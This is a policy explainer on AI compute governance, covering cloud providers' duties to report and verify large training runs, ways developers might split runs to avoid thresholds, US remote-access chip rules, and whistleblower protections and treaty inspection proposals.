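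Banks over-report because they are punished far more for reporting too little than for reporting too much. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to failures in its money laundering controls and agreed to pay about $3 billion. A bank that files a needless report loses only some staff time, and federal law shields it from a lawsuit by the customer, so employees file when in doubt. The economist Előd Takáts has described this as crying wolf, because if fines for failing to report are too high, banks report so much that investigators can no longer pick out the serious cases.

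### The four roles

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers.

As a securer, the provider guards the building, keeps the machines' built-in software up to date and keeps customers' work separate. The customer has to protect its accounts and train its staff. If both do this well, they can probably stop opportunistic thieves, but Heim and colleagues consider such measures "almost certainly inadequate" against hackers backed by a state. They suggest legal standards like those for data centres that hold medical or military data. Such standards would benefit every developer in the building without requiring anyone to report anything.

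Record keeping requires little new work, because providers already store data on their customers for billing, maintenance and fraud detection. A law would specify what they keep and for how long. Most of the data could stay with the provider until an authority had legal grounds to request it, for instance after an accident, when investigators need to find out who trained a model and where.

A provider acting as a verifier also compares what the customer has declared with what the machines did. If a developer says it is training several small models, the provider can check that it is not training one large one. The provider could also ask for proof that the developer has notified the government before giving it access to the chips. Neither the American reporting duty of 2024 nor the EU's current one includes a check of this kind. Heim and colleagues propose spot checks for less risky work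 and continuous monitoring for the rest.

A provider acting as an enforcer refuses, slows or stops a customer's work. Providers can easily close an account, but they cannot block a single model without looking at the customer's code. In the United States, they would also need new legal authority to halt a run on the government's behalf, and Heim and colleagues would add an appeals process. The decision should rest with a regulator. Stopping a 20,000-chip run for a week by mistake would waste more than $3 million of computing time, based on the EU study's estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, and the provider might compete with the company it stopped.

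### What a provider can learn without reading the data

The provider's bill for the worked example shows 20,000 chips for 1,250 hours, or 4.5 million seconds. This gives an upper limit on the computation:

20,000 × (4.5 × 10^6) × 10^15 = 9 × 10^25 FLOP

The provider therefore knows that the customer cannot have passed 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. In 8-bit arithmetic the customer could have reached 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, so the provider would need measurements of how heavily the chips were used to rule out that the customer passed 10^26.

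The limit covers everything the customer did with the chips. The same bill could come from training one large model, training five smaller ones or answering users' questions for two months. To tell these apart, the provider can look at other records it keeps to run the data centre.

| Record | What it shows | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented and hours used | The most computation the customer can have done | Hardly at all |
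| Traffic between machines | Whether many machines are working on one job | Yes, but the job becomes less efficient |
| Traffic to the outside | Little during training, much more when users are sending requests | Yes, by adding false traffic |
| Electricity use | How hard the chips are working, and whether the load is steady | Yes, at a substantial cost |

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and found that they often collected such data already, to make their services run better. In research settings, software has classified jobs correctly from these readings about 95% of the time, but Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means a false report to a regulator. They suggest asking the customer to declare what the job is, and following up when the readings are unclear.

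None of these records shows what data went into the model, so a provider could not have checked compliance with the lower American threshold for biological models.

Customers may still object that the records are confidential. Their code and data stay private, but the size and dates of a training run are also trade secrets, since a rival could use them to guess when the next model will appear. Heim and colleagues answer that the scheme would cover only a few large companies, that privacy law mainly protects individuals, and that a provider could report only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. The first two points address most concerns about personal privacy, but they are less effective against concerns about commercial secrets. However, the provider already holds this information, so most of the added risk comes from the government's copy, and a law could restrict who sees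 that copy and punish leaks.

Foreign customers also have reason to worry that the provider's government will gain access to their data. Heim and colleagues point out that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to seek access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts, and that Chinese law requires companies to help the country's intelligence services. For customers in allied countries, they suggest that an American provider report to the customer's own government, which could then share some of the information with Washington. A French developer would probably find this easier to accept than having the provider report directly to Washington.

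### Providers with a stake in the customer

Cloud providers commonly own part of the AI developers they would report, whereas banks rarely own part of the companies they report. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. An investor profits if the developer's next model succeeds, so it has a reason to overlook a training run that the developer failed to declare. Google also competes with Anthropic, and a competitor might report too readily or use what it learns as a verifier to plan its own models.

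Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" where a cloud provider and its customer have close ties. They propose outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and, in the longer term, rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers. Governments could license providers, and competition authorities could limit the closest partnerships. A fixed reporting threshold would also help. A provider that must report every job above a certain size, as banks must report large cash transactions, has less room to favour a partner or harass a rival than one that reports whatever it finds suspicious.

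Rules on independence cannot help when the developer owns the data centre. Heim and colleagues would treat a company's internal use of its chips like a sale to a customer, so Google could not avoid the scheme by using its own chips. That closes the legal gap, but the report would still come from the company that trained the model. Officials would have to rely on inspections and on employees who come forward.

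Of the five leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware, and both rent from their investors. A regulator would learn more from cloud providers' reports on smaller developers that rent from companies with no stake in them. These are also the developers the regulator is least likely to know about.

### One run, two providers

Suppose a developer wants to use 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP on a model without anyone noticing. It rents 30,000 chips from one provider for 58 days, saves the half-trained model and finishes the job on 30,000 chips at another:

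first provider: 30,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (5 × 10^6 seconds) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP

second provider: 6 × 10^25 FLOP

whole run: 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

If providers report only jobs above 10^26 FLOP, neither provider reports a training run split between them into jobs below that threshold. The developer must still report the whole model, but if it doesn't, there will be no provider reports to reveal the omission.

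Some bank customers divide a large cash deposit into several small ones to avoid a report. This is called structuring, and in the United States it is a crime even if the money was obtained legally. A law on computing power could likewise forbid developers to divide a training run to avoid a report.

To make it possible to detect a training run split between cloud providers, the providers would have to report jobs well below the legal threshold to a central body that adds them up. That body would also need to know that both jobs belong to the same developer, which may have rented the chips through two subsidiaries. The reports' usefulness therefore depends on how well providers check their customers' identities. Orders split among gene synthesis companies raise the same problem. Providers could instead share the information directly with each other, but this would reveal their customers' secrets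 and might breach competition law, so a public body is the better recipient.

Heim and colleagues want providers to record how fast a customer is computing as well as the total, so that they can spot a customer who is on course to cross the threshold but stops short. Using 30,000 chips, the developer would pass 10^26 FLOP in about 96 days. Each provider could notice on its own that the developer had stopped short, but only the combined reports would show that the two jobs might be one run.

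Heim and colleagues doubted that many developers would split a training run among providers to keep each share below the threshold. They assumed that each new generation of models would need about ten times as much computation as the last, and that the threshold would be just above the existing models, so a developer would need more than ten providers. The very largest runs would still need many providers, about seventy for a run of 7 × 10^27 FLOP. But the leading models have now passed the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and a developer somewhat behind them needs only two providers.

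*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) examines runs divided in time, runs divided among several sites at once, and training disguised as other work. It concludes that detection is probably feasible with data that providers can already collect. The proposed method would flag suspicious combinations of jobs for inspection, without needing to prove that a job is training.

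They make five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten providers can host the training of a leading model.
- Providers can measure each job's size, speed and network traffic without reading its contents.
- Providers know who their customers are.
- Providers share information about large jobs with each other or with a central body.
- A developer wants to finish within about 18 months, because a model that takes three years or more will be out of date.

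The first assumption looks doubtful for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. About 5,300 H100-class chips could do that much computation in 18 months, and far more than ten companies must own that many. Seferis and Fist say the precise number of providers is not significant, which is true if all of them take part, but a provider outside the scheme could hide its whole share of a run. The fourth assumption is the hardest to meet, as Seferis and Fist acknowledge, because the United States, the EU and China would have to cooperate.

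Their method would fail if developers learned to train the parts of a leading model almost independently, with hardly any data passing between sites. When the paper's evidence was gathered, researchers had done something similar only with far smaller models. Seferis and Fist also did not test the method on real data from a provider. Fist was a lead author on *Governing Through the Cloud* too, so the paper is not an independent check of what providers can measure.

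Seferis and Fist accept extra false alarms in order to miss fewer runs. For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, they suggest that providers treat jobs above about 10^24 as possible parts of a larger run. A customer with 1,000 chips would reach that level in a month. By the pattern described earlier, each tenfold range of training compute contains about 15 notable new models a year, so fewer than 60 would fall between 10^24 FLOP and the largest run that existing hardware could support. If providers also reported a hundred experiments and other jobs for each of these models, the central body would receive up to 6,000 reports a year, about one for every 770 suspicious activity reports that banks file. A small office could read them all, unless legislators copied the penalties that banks face, because providers would then protect themselves by reporting much smaller jobs too.

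### The American proposal of January 2024

The Commerce Department proposed a partial version of this scheme in January 2024, under Biden's executive order. American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer and find out who ultimately owned it. They would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a model large enough to meet the order's conditions.

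American customers were exempt. The proposal relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president control dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. The department could have told a provider to restrict an account, or a whole country's access, but only in response to a pattern of malicious cyber activity. It could not have stopped a foreign customer from training a model merely because someone might misuse it later.

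The identity checks were much broader than the reports on training, and would have required even a small foreign company renting a web server to prove who it was. In 2023 the president's telecommunications advisory committee had criticised such checks as ineffective against hackers, intrusive, and harmful to American providers in foreign markets. Heim and colleagues would check only customers with enough computing power to train a leading model, whether foreign or American. That design is better for overseeing AI, because a developer in California can train a dangerous model as easily as one abroad.

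The rule was still a proposal when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the department does not appear to have issued a final version. The revocation did not rule out the identity checks, which had a separate basis in an order Trump signed in January 2021. But a June 2026 bill, the Cloud Security Act, suggests that no general duty to report had taken effect. The bill would allow providers to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department voluntarily, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Representative Josh Gottheimer, one of its sponsors, said it would give companies "the legal clarity they need" to do so. The sponsors would have had little reason to propose this if providers already had to report.

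### From reports to licences

Congress and the Commerce Department have since concentrated on denying Chinese companies access to American chips. For years, a Chinese company that could not buy these chips could legally rent them. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that export law covers the movement of goods, software and technology, and that data centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East built businesses renting chips to customers in China. According to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026), cloud companies had operated for nearly twenty years on the understanding that renting out computing power was not an export.

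The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) control remote use of chips as it controls their export. BIS would decide which chips, countries and uses to cover. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think-tank brief, supports the idea but finds that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly. The Senate had not voted on the bill by the end of July, and like the bills on gene synthesis, it will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends.

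The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre abroad that will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. If the data centre takes on such a customer later, its owner or operator needs a licence then. Data centres must investigate who owns or controls their customers. Those that already served such companies when the rule took effect have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, or they may be unable to buy more chips. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts.

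The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip like the H100 scores about 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 750 such chips. At 40% of peak speed, these would take almost four years to complete the worked example and more than ten to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. The rule thus covers customers far too small to train a leading model alone.

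BIS also adds together the computing power of linked data centres that operate as one. This stops an operator from dividing a Chinese customer's work among its own sites. The rule might not catch a customer who rented 700 chips from each of several unrelated companies, because no single operator would know the total.

The legal basis may be contested. Senator McCormick's office (2025), arguing for the Senate bill, said that BIS had "no authority to require a license" for remote access to chips. The November rule works around this by requiring a licence both to supply chips to data centres and to change who uses them. But a chip does not move when it gains a Chinese user, so a court might question whether anyone has exported or transferred it. The Remote Access Security Act would settle that question.

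The November rule partly addresses the objection that customers will move abroad. If only American data centres had to check their customers, a developer could avoid the checks by renting in Malaysia. But the duty applies wherever the chips are used, so a data centre there must comply or risk losing its supply of them. Heim and colleagues had suggested using access to chips in a similar way, to persuade other countries to join a common scheme. They warned that this could hurt American chip makers and would work only while the United States and its allies led in chip production. Chinese companies have already trained large models without Nvidia hardware, and the rule does not let BIS see what they do on Chinese-made chips at home.

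BIS will learn from licence applications which Chinese companies want to rent American chips abroad, but unlike the 2024 proposal, the rule does not require reports of training runs. Its requirements also depend more on the customer's nationality than on the amount of computing. A data centre in Malaysia must investigate a Chinese customer that wants 800 chips, but it has no duty under the rule to report a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP by a French company that rents 30,000.

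## Tips from citizens and company insiders

A developer that wants to hide a training run can say nothing to regulators and use its own data centre, so that no cloud provider reports it. But it still needs people to do the work, and any of them might tell the authorities, as might a builder, supplier or neighbour. Scientists working on disarmament in the Cold War had a similar problem with secret weapons factories, and some wanted treaties to rely partly on reports from ordinary people.

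### Inspection by the people

Melman (1958), in *Inspection for Disarmament*, gave the idea its best-known form. Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, asked whether inspectors could stop a country from secretly building 200 to 400 large missiles, which he thought enough to devastate any of the largest countries. From the price of a missile, he estimated that each took 400,000 hours of work:

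(200 to 400) × 400,000 hours ÷ 2,000 hours a year = 40,000 to 80,000 person-years

Inspectors would struggle to find well-hidden missiles, but building them would be a large project that needed workers from almost every technical trade, and a single defector could reveal it. Melman therefore wanted treaties to make reporting violations a duty of every citizen. An international inspectorate would get broadcasting time and newspaper space to explain what to look for, and people would write to it by ordinary post. It would constantly mail itself test letters from all over the country to check that letters were getting through. The inspectorate would protect anyone who came forward, possibly by helping them move abroad.

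Pollsters asked people in six countries whether they would report someone who was secretly making forbidden weapons. The share who said yes ranged from 50% in Britain to 83% in Japan. Melman thought that even half as many people willing to report would be a serious obstacle to cheating. Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, criticized the question for asking about "someone" in the respondent's country, since many people may have imagined a criminal rather than their own government.

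Portnoy listed four requirements for a tip system. Enough people must be willing to report violations, they must have a safe way to do it, they must know about a violation and recognise it as one, and the authority must be able to tell true reports from false ones.

Melman's argument about the single defector depends heavily on how many people know. Suppose, as an invented figure, that each person who understands a secret project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting it in a given year, whatever the others do. For n people:

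chance of at least one report = 1 − 0.999^n

If 40,000 people know, a report is practically certain. With 300 people the chance is 26%, and with 30 it is 3%. Portnoy likewise pointed out that thousands of people would know about a secret missile programme, but that a small group of scientists and politicians could put together a few nuclear bombs that fit in suitcases. A training run is more like the suitcase bombs, because probably no more than a few hundred people understand what a developer's largest run is for. That number will fall if developers automate more of their research.

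### Rotblat's case for societal verification

The idea faded in the 1960s. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the project to build the first atomic bomb, revived it after the Cold War. In *Societal Verification*, Rotblat (1993) argued that catching 90% to 95% of violations was acceptable for conventional arms, but not in a world that had abolished nuclear weapons, because a country that kept even a few bombs could blackmail the rest. He did not expect instruments and inspectors to catch enough violations, so he wanted the public to report the ones they missed.

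The treaty would require each country to make reporting both a legal right and a legal duty, so telling an international body about a secret weapons programme would no longer be treason. Rotblat also wanted scientists to watch for signs in their own fields, such as colleagues who stopped publishing, laboratories that hired more young researchers than their stated work needed, and large orders for particular equipment. These signs would be less useful for AI because the leading companies already keep much of their research secret, and they all hire quickly and buy chips in bulk.

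Supporters disagreed about whether to pay people for reports. The physicist Leo Szilard had suggested a tax-free award of $1 million, which the accused government would pay and get back if the information proved false. Rotblat thought rewards might encourage false reports and preferred to appeal to conscience. He also proposed ignoring anonymous reports and possibly punishing deliberate hoaxes.

According to Portnoy, the most persistent criticism was that most governments would reject the plan, especially those of closed societies such as the Soviet Union. In 1960, a scientist put the idea to Nikita Khrushchev, who said he would sign such a proposal "at any time". He would have had to keep this promise only if other governments took up the proposal.

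Another objection is that people, especially in closed societies, would be too afraid of their own government to report. Melman accepted that inspection in the Soviet Union might have to depend almost entirely on the inspectors. Portnoy could not see how anyone would deliver a reward or guarantee a journey abroad if a hostile government opposed it.

Rotblat replied that a dictatorship could refuse the treaty, which other countries would take as a sign that it wanted the bomb, and face sanctions. Or it could sign and accept monitoring offices on its territory, where a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation. This is a reasonable answer for a dictatorship that fears sanctions. But a government that signs in bad faith can still use an unrelated charge to arrest anyone who reports a violation, and its citizens know this. People would be least able to report a secret programme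 in the countries where it would be easiest to run.

No disarmament treaty has tested the idea. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a workshop report from Princeton University, reports that a "Rotblat clause" was proposed during talks on the treaty banning nuclear weapons, but that negotiators did not agree on it.

### What happened when governments asked for tips

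Governments have much more experience asking the public for tips about terrorism. In the United States, police officers and members of the public report suspicious behaviour, and analysts at regional "fusion centres" decide which reports to share nationally. In 2013, GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, found that 27,855 reports had been shared by October 2012, more than eight times as many as in January 2010. The FBI had opened 1,287 investigations from them in about three years, roughly one for every 22 reports.

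Nobody knows how many attacks those investigations prevented. The FBI did not systematically track how many reports led to arrests or convictions. Nextgov's *See Something Say Something Has Aided 2,000 Probes, But How Many Arrests?* (2013) reported more than 2,000 investigations later that year, but the bureau still could not say how many arrests had resulted. The Department of Homeland Security judged 69% of a sample of 3,044 reports to be useful or potentially useful. Its criteria included whether a report identified a person or place or described the incident in detail, so a thorough report about an innocent person could meet them.

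According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012), a Senate inquiry reviewed 13 months of intelligence reports from the fusion centres, which are not the same as public tips, and found none that had uncovered a terrorist threat. Homeland Security officials credited the centres with helping to uncover several plots, including one against the New York subway.

British police publish a slightly better measure. Of nearly 31,000 public reports in 2017, about 21% produced useful intelligence, according to Counter Terrorism Policing (2018). Its *Our mission* (2025) says that the police receive about 22,000 contacts in a year and that staff passed one in five to officers. These figures may overstate the value of the reports, because the police are assessing their own scheme and "useful" can mean a small addition to an existing case.

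Some of the useless reports harmed people. ACLU of Northern California's *Gill v. DOJ (Challenge to Federal Suspicious Activity Reporting)* describes five Americans who sued the government in 2014. The organisation helped represent them, so it presents their side. One, a 76-year-old photographer, had taken pictures of a painted gas tank in Boston, and an FBI agent came to his home in California months later. Another had waited for his mother at a railway station, where an observer described him as "surveying entry/exit points". Khaled Ibrahim, who bought equipment for a Silicon Valley computer company, was reported for trying to buy a large number of computers at an electronics shop.

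Ibrahim's case shows how a public appeal for tips about AI hardware could lead people to report ordinary buyers. Buying many computers is normal in the industry, and a shop assistant cannot tell whether an order is for a secret laboratory or an office upgrade. The ACLU also complains that several reports dwelt on the men's religion or ethnic background, and that files can be kept for up to 30 years even if the FBI finds no link to terrorism. The lawsuit failed, and a federal appeals court upheld the reporting standard, according to Justia's *Gill v. DOJ* (2019). Courthouse News quotes the judges' view that tips require only "mere suspicion".

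### Why most reports of a hidden site would be wrong

Hidden training sites, like malicious DNA orders, would be so rare that even careful observers would produce mostly false alarms. The following figures are all invented. Suppose a country has 5,000 large buildings that could hold a data centre, and five of them hide a training site. Observers report 60% of the hidden sites and, by mistake, 2% of the other buildings:

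correct reports: 0.60 × 5 = 3

false reports: 0.02 × 4,995 ≈ 100

About 3 reports in 103 are right. The table shows what happens if one part of the example changes.

| Change | Correct reports | False reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 100 |
| Observers report every hidden site | 5 | 100 |
| Observers wrongly report 0.2% of other buildings, not 2% | 3 | 10 |
| Officials act only if two independent observers report a building | 1.8 | 2 |

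A given report is much more likely to be right if observers make fewer mistakes, but only slightly more likely if they are more vigilant. Requiring two reports makes about half of them correct, but officials then miss three of the five hidden sites on average. This also assumes that observers make unrelated mistakes, when in practice two neighbours will hear the same fans and draw the same wrong conclusion.

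Officials can manage a flood of false reports if they can dismiss most of them with little effort. Portnoy was reassured by the record of the European Commission on Human Rights, which had received more than 4,600 complaints since 1953. It rejected about 95% without asking the accused government for a reply, and only about 18 cases reached the final stage. But lawyers can often tell from a complaint alone that it falls outside the rules. A report of a humming warehouse looks much the same whether it is true or false, so someone has to check satellite images or electricity records before dismissing it.

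Portnoy and Rotblat worried that a cheating government would send in false reports to exhaust the investigators or discredit the system. A language model could now write a thousand plausible reports of this kind in an afternoon.

### What a neighbour can notice

Neighbours of a large data centre can notice its construction, generators and noise, and read its permit applications. Electricians and delivery drivers also learn how much power the building can draw and perhaps which company made the servers. These signs may be missing if the developer puts its chips in an old factory that already has a strong electricity supply.

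None of these signs shows whether the computers are training a model or answering users' questions. An electrician who has worked inside the building may know that it holds 20,000 chips but not whether they are all working on one model. Bansak (2012) imagined people using earthquake detectors on their phones to help monitor a ban on nuclear tests. This could work because an explosion shakes the ground in a recognisable way, whereas a training run produces no comparable signal that people outside can detect.

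A neighbour also cannot tell whether a training run has been declared. American and European reporting rules treat the details of training runs as confidential, so nobody outside government would know whether a report was missing. Publishing a register of large data centres, without saying what they are used for, would help a little, because anyone could then report a site that was not on it.

Melman's citizens had only to recognise a forbidden object, such as a missile, but a data centre is legal, and so is nearly everything that happens inside it. Public reports would be much more useful under a treaty that required every large data centre to be declared. An undeclared one would then be a violation by itself, so observers would not need to know its purpose.

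Organised amateurs and research groups can do better than neighbours, but they choose where to look. The Princeton workshop's organisers found that independent nuclear analysts, most of them in the United States and Western Europe, tend to study countries their own governments already distrust. Analysts of data centres could easily do the same and pay less attention to a secret training run in a friendly country.

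### What past whistleblowers had in common

An insider can know what a training run is for, which should greatly reduce mistakes. If observers in the invented example wrongly reported only one in 5,000 innocent buildings, about three-quarters of their reports would be correct.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers who such insiders are and what happens to them. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of well-known whistleblowers, kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. For each, they used interviews and news reports to fill in 58 fields, such as the person's job, motives and treatment afterwards.

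At least 27 of the 30 people worked for the organisation they reported, and roughly 80% of these insiders were executives or mid-level employees. At least 87% seem to have had moral motives, often mixed with others. A third had a grudge, and 27% had some financial motive. Half first raised the matter inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually told someone outside it.

Employers or others retaliated against 57% to 67% of these whistleblowers. The lower figure counts only clear cases, and the upper one includes cases where the record is uncertain. Between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unfairly, and at least four people received death threats. Fear of retaliation had discouraged at least 43% before they came forward, and a similar share had doubted that anyone would act on what they said.

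The sample contains only famous people whose reports succeeded, as Beri and Baker acknowledge. Whistleblowers in general may therefore face retaliation less often than those in the sample, since being sacked or threatened helps make a case famous. The motives are even harder to generalise from, because people who wanted money and saw none on offer may have kept quiet, and the study could not count them.

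Tips from insiders will probably come too late to stop a training run. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first reported within a year of discovering the problem. That was soon enough in most cases because the wrongdoing typically lasted about three years, but the training run in the worked example lasts only 52 days. Unless the insider decides unusually fast, training will be over before the authorities hear of it. They could still examine the model and punish the developer, but a thief or a reckless developer might already have used it.

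### Would rewards help?

Beri and Baker want governments to pay AI whistleblowers a share of any penalty. They cite the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, which pays 10% to 30% of the sanctions that result from a tip. Its whistleblower programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. They also cite a review of experiments in which rewards made people more likely to report wrongdoing. Only four of the 30 people in their own cases used a legal process that could have paid them, so those cases offer little evidence on whether rewards encourage reporting.

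One reply to Rotblat's worry about false reports is that the number of false tips matters less than how many lead to punishment. If innocent companies are punished, they have no reason to obey the law, but a false tip that officials reject does little damage. This is right about deterrence, but officials need staff to sort the tips. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 whistleblowers. Critics say that only 30 to 50 employees sort the tips, which would mean 500 to 830 a year for each employee, or two or three every working day. An office for AI would probably receive far fewer tips, because it would oversee far fewer companies.

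Paying whistleblowers a percentage of the penalty, as the SEC does, may not be enough in AI, where staff earn so much. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, based on self-reported figures. The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million, so the SEC's 10% to 30% would yield $100,000 to $300,000, or at most about half a year's pay for someone who might lose a career. The offer would be more serious in the EU, which can fine developers €15 million or more. The same percentages of €15 million would yield €1.5 million to €4.5 million.

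Beri and Baker suggest raising the penalties or the percentage paid to the whistleblower, while keeping the reward below the penalty. Otherwise a company and an employee could arrange a violation, collect the reward and split the profit. But there is no penalty to share when nobody has broken a law. In California, developers have no duty to give notice of a training run, so an employee who reported a secret one would get nothing.

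### Whom the law protects

Since January 2026, SB 53 has given special protection to employees of AI developers whose job is to assess, manage or deal with critical safety risks, but not to engineers who run data centres. Covered employees can report a breach of the law, or a danger that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The danger must also take one of a few listed forms, such as help with a biological weapon.

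An older California law protects nearly all workers who report a violation of any federal, state or local law, either to the government or inside the company. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out that this leaves a gap, because a company may not break any law by releasing a model that its tests show can help people make biological weapons. SB 53 partly fills that gap, but it would probably not protect an employee who knew only that the company had trained a very large model in secret.

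US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover contractors and both current and former employees, and would protect reports of serious dangers even when no law has been broken.

In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened a reporting channel that people can use anonymously. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblowing law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. A developer breaches the Act if it fails to notify the Commission of a model it has to declare, so the law protects people who report an undeclared run.

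| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU AI Office channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in December 2026 | In force | Lapses in early January unless Congress passes it | Open, with legal protection since August |
| Who is protected | Staff who handle critical safety risks | Current and former staff, contractors | People who learn of a breach through their work |
| What they can report | Catastrophic dangers, breaches of SB 53 | Serious dangers, breaches of federal law, weak security | Breaches of the AI Act |
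| An undeclared run by itself | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Covered if the developer had to notify the Commission |
| Reward | None | None | None |

These protections don't work well together. The people who know most about the largest runs work mainly in California, but the only authority that must be told about those runs in advance is in Brussels. The older California law protects employees who report violations of American law, but not European law. A federal law lets employees reveal trade secrets in confidence to report a suspected violation of law, but only to American officials or a lawyer. An engineer in San Francisco who told the AI Office about an undeclared model could therefore be fired and sued, and might find it hard to enforce European protection against an American employer.

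Ganz and Koch, who both advised the AI Office on its channel, describe further problems particular to AI companies. About half of an engineer's pay may be in shares, and most laws do not say clearly whether a sacked whistleblower can recover them. Many engineers depend on their employer for a visa, so dismissal may force them to leave the country before a court hears their case. Safety researchers may have no protection in some states, where the law treats their warnings as ordinary work because finding dangers is their job.

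Contracts can also silence people. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between giving up their shares and promising never to criticise the company. The company apologised and dropped the terms. LawAI notes that other companies can still use broad confidentiality agreements unless a law makes them unenforceable against whistleblowers. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce these agreements even without such a law, but few employees want to risk being sued.

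A good law is of limited use if nobody competent reads the reports. Ganz and Koch recommend that agencies employ technical experts and publish figures on how many reports they receive and what happens to them. They cite the EU rules, which require authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and give a substantive answer within three months. An answer that takes three months would come too late to stop most training runs, but a deadline should reassure people who doubt that anyone will listen.

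### Article X of the draft treaty

*Article X*, from If Anyone Builds It, goes much further than any of these laws. It is part of a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI. The treaty would create an international agency, the ISIA, to look for hidden chips, undeclared data centres and forbidden training. Article X calls individuals "a key source of information" for that agency, alongside the intelligence that governments gather.

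The article protects almost anyone with relevant information, including employees, suppliers, officials and researchers, as well as relatives who might suffer because of a report. Whistleblowers must act in good faith and provide credible information. Governments must prevent retaliation and offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, travel documents and safe transit. Confidentiality agreements that forbid such reports are void. Anyone can report anonymously, which Rotblat would not have allowed. The article also promises incentives, but does not specify whether they are financial.

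A credible report can lead to a "challenge inspection". If a majority of the agency's Executive Council approves the inspection, the country has 24 hours to let inspectors in. During that time, officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. Each country faces at most 20 such inspections a year, unless the council changes the limit.

MIRI's plan avoids the main weakness of public reporting under current law. An undeclared data centre would itself break the treaty, so a builder or electrician could usefully report one without knowing what it was for. The 24 hours before inspectors arrive are also less of a problem than they seem, because the developer could not easily remove 20,000 chips and their cooling equipment under observation. It could still copy the model's weights elsewhere and wipe the machines in that time, since the weights in the worked example would take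 up about 800 gigabytes in 16-bit form.

The limit of 20 inspections would matter more. If all 103 reports in the invented example came from one country and the council had no way to rank them, choosing 20 at random would give it a 48% chance of finding at least one of the three real sites reported. With good satellite and electricity data, it could choose far better. Without that data, a government could protect a real site by arranging for false reports about other places.

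Article X also depends on whistleblowers in closed societies being able to reach the agency and leave the country. Other countries can offer asylum, but the whistleblower's own government controls whether the family can leave. The treaty makes mistreating them a violation, which gives governments some reason not to do it. But a government that is hiding a forbidden data centre has already accepted the risk of being caught in one violation, and the risk of another may not deter it much.

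Keeping a source's name secret may not protect them, even in a freer country. A majority of the council won't vote for an inspection without details, and some members are governments that might pass those details on. If only 30 people knew about the site, the developer can infer from the inspectors' arrival that one of the 30 probably talked. The agency could also inspect sites at random, so that a visit did not always mean a tip, but Article X provides only for inspections based on suspicion.

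## Checking declared training runs and finding undeclared ones

An inspector who visits a data centre to follow up a tip can learn almost nothing about what its machines are computing without special tools, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University. Researchers have been designing such tools, mostly for use under a treaty between rival governments, but a national regulator could also use many of them to check companies.

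### What inspectors have to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews, assume that companies would declare their large clusters and what they use them for. Inspectors would then have to establish that:

- developers used the declared computing as they stated
- declared data centres hold no undeclared runs
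- no undeclared data centres exist, including large collections of chips spread over several places.

If all of this is true, every large run has been declared. Baker and colleagues add the task of checking that the declared work meets the rules, for instance that a model passed a required safety test. This check matters less under a law that only requires a report.

A developer who wants to cheat will look for the weakest check, so perfecting one check achieves little if another is poor. The developer could also hide half of a run in a declared data centre and half in a secret one. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors use each check to look for violations about half the size of the run they want to rule out.

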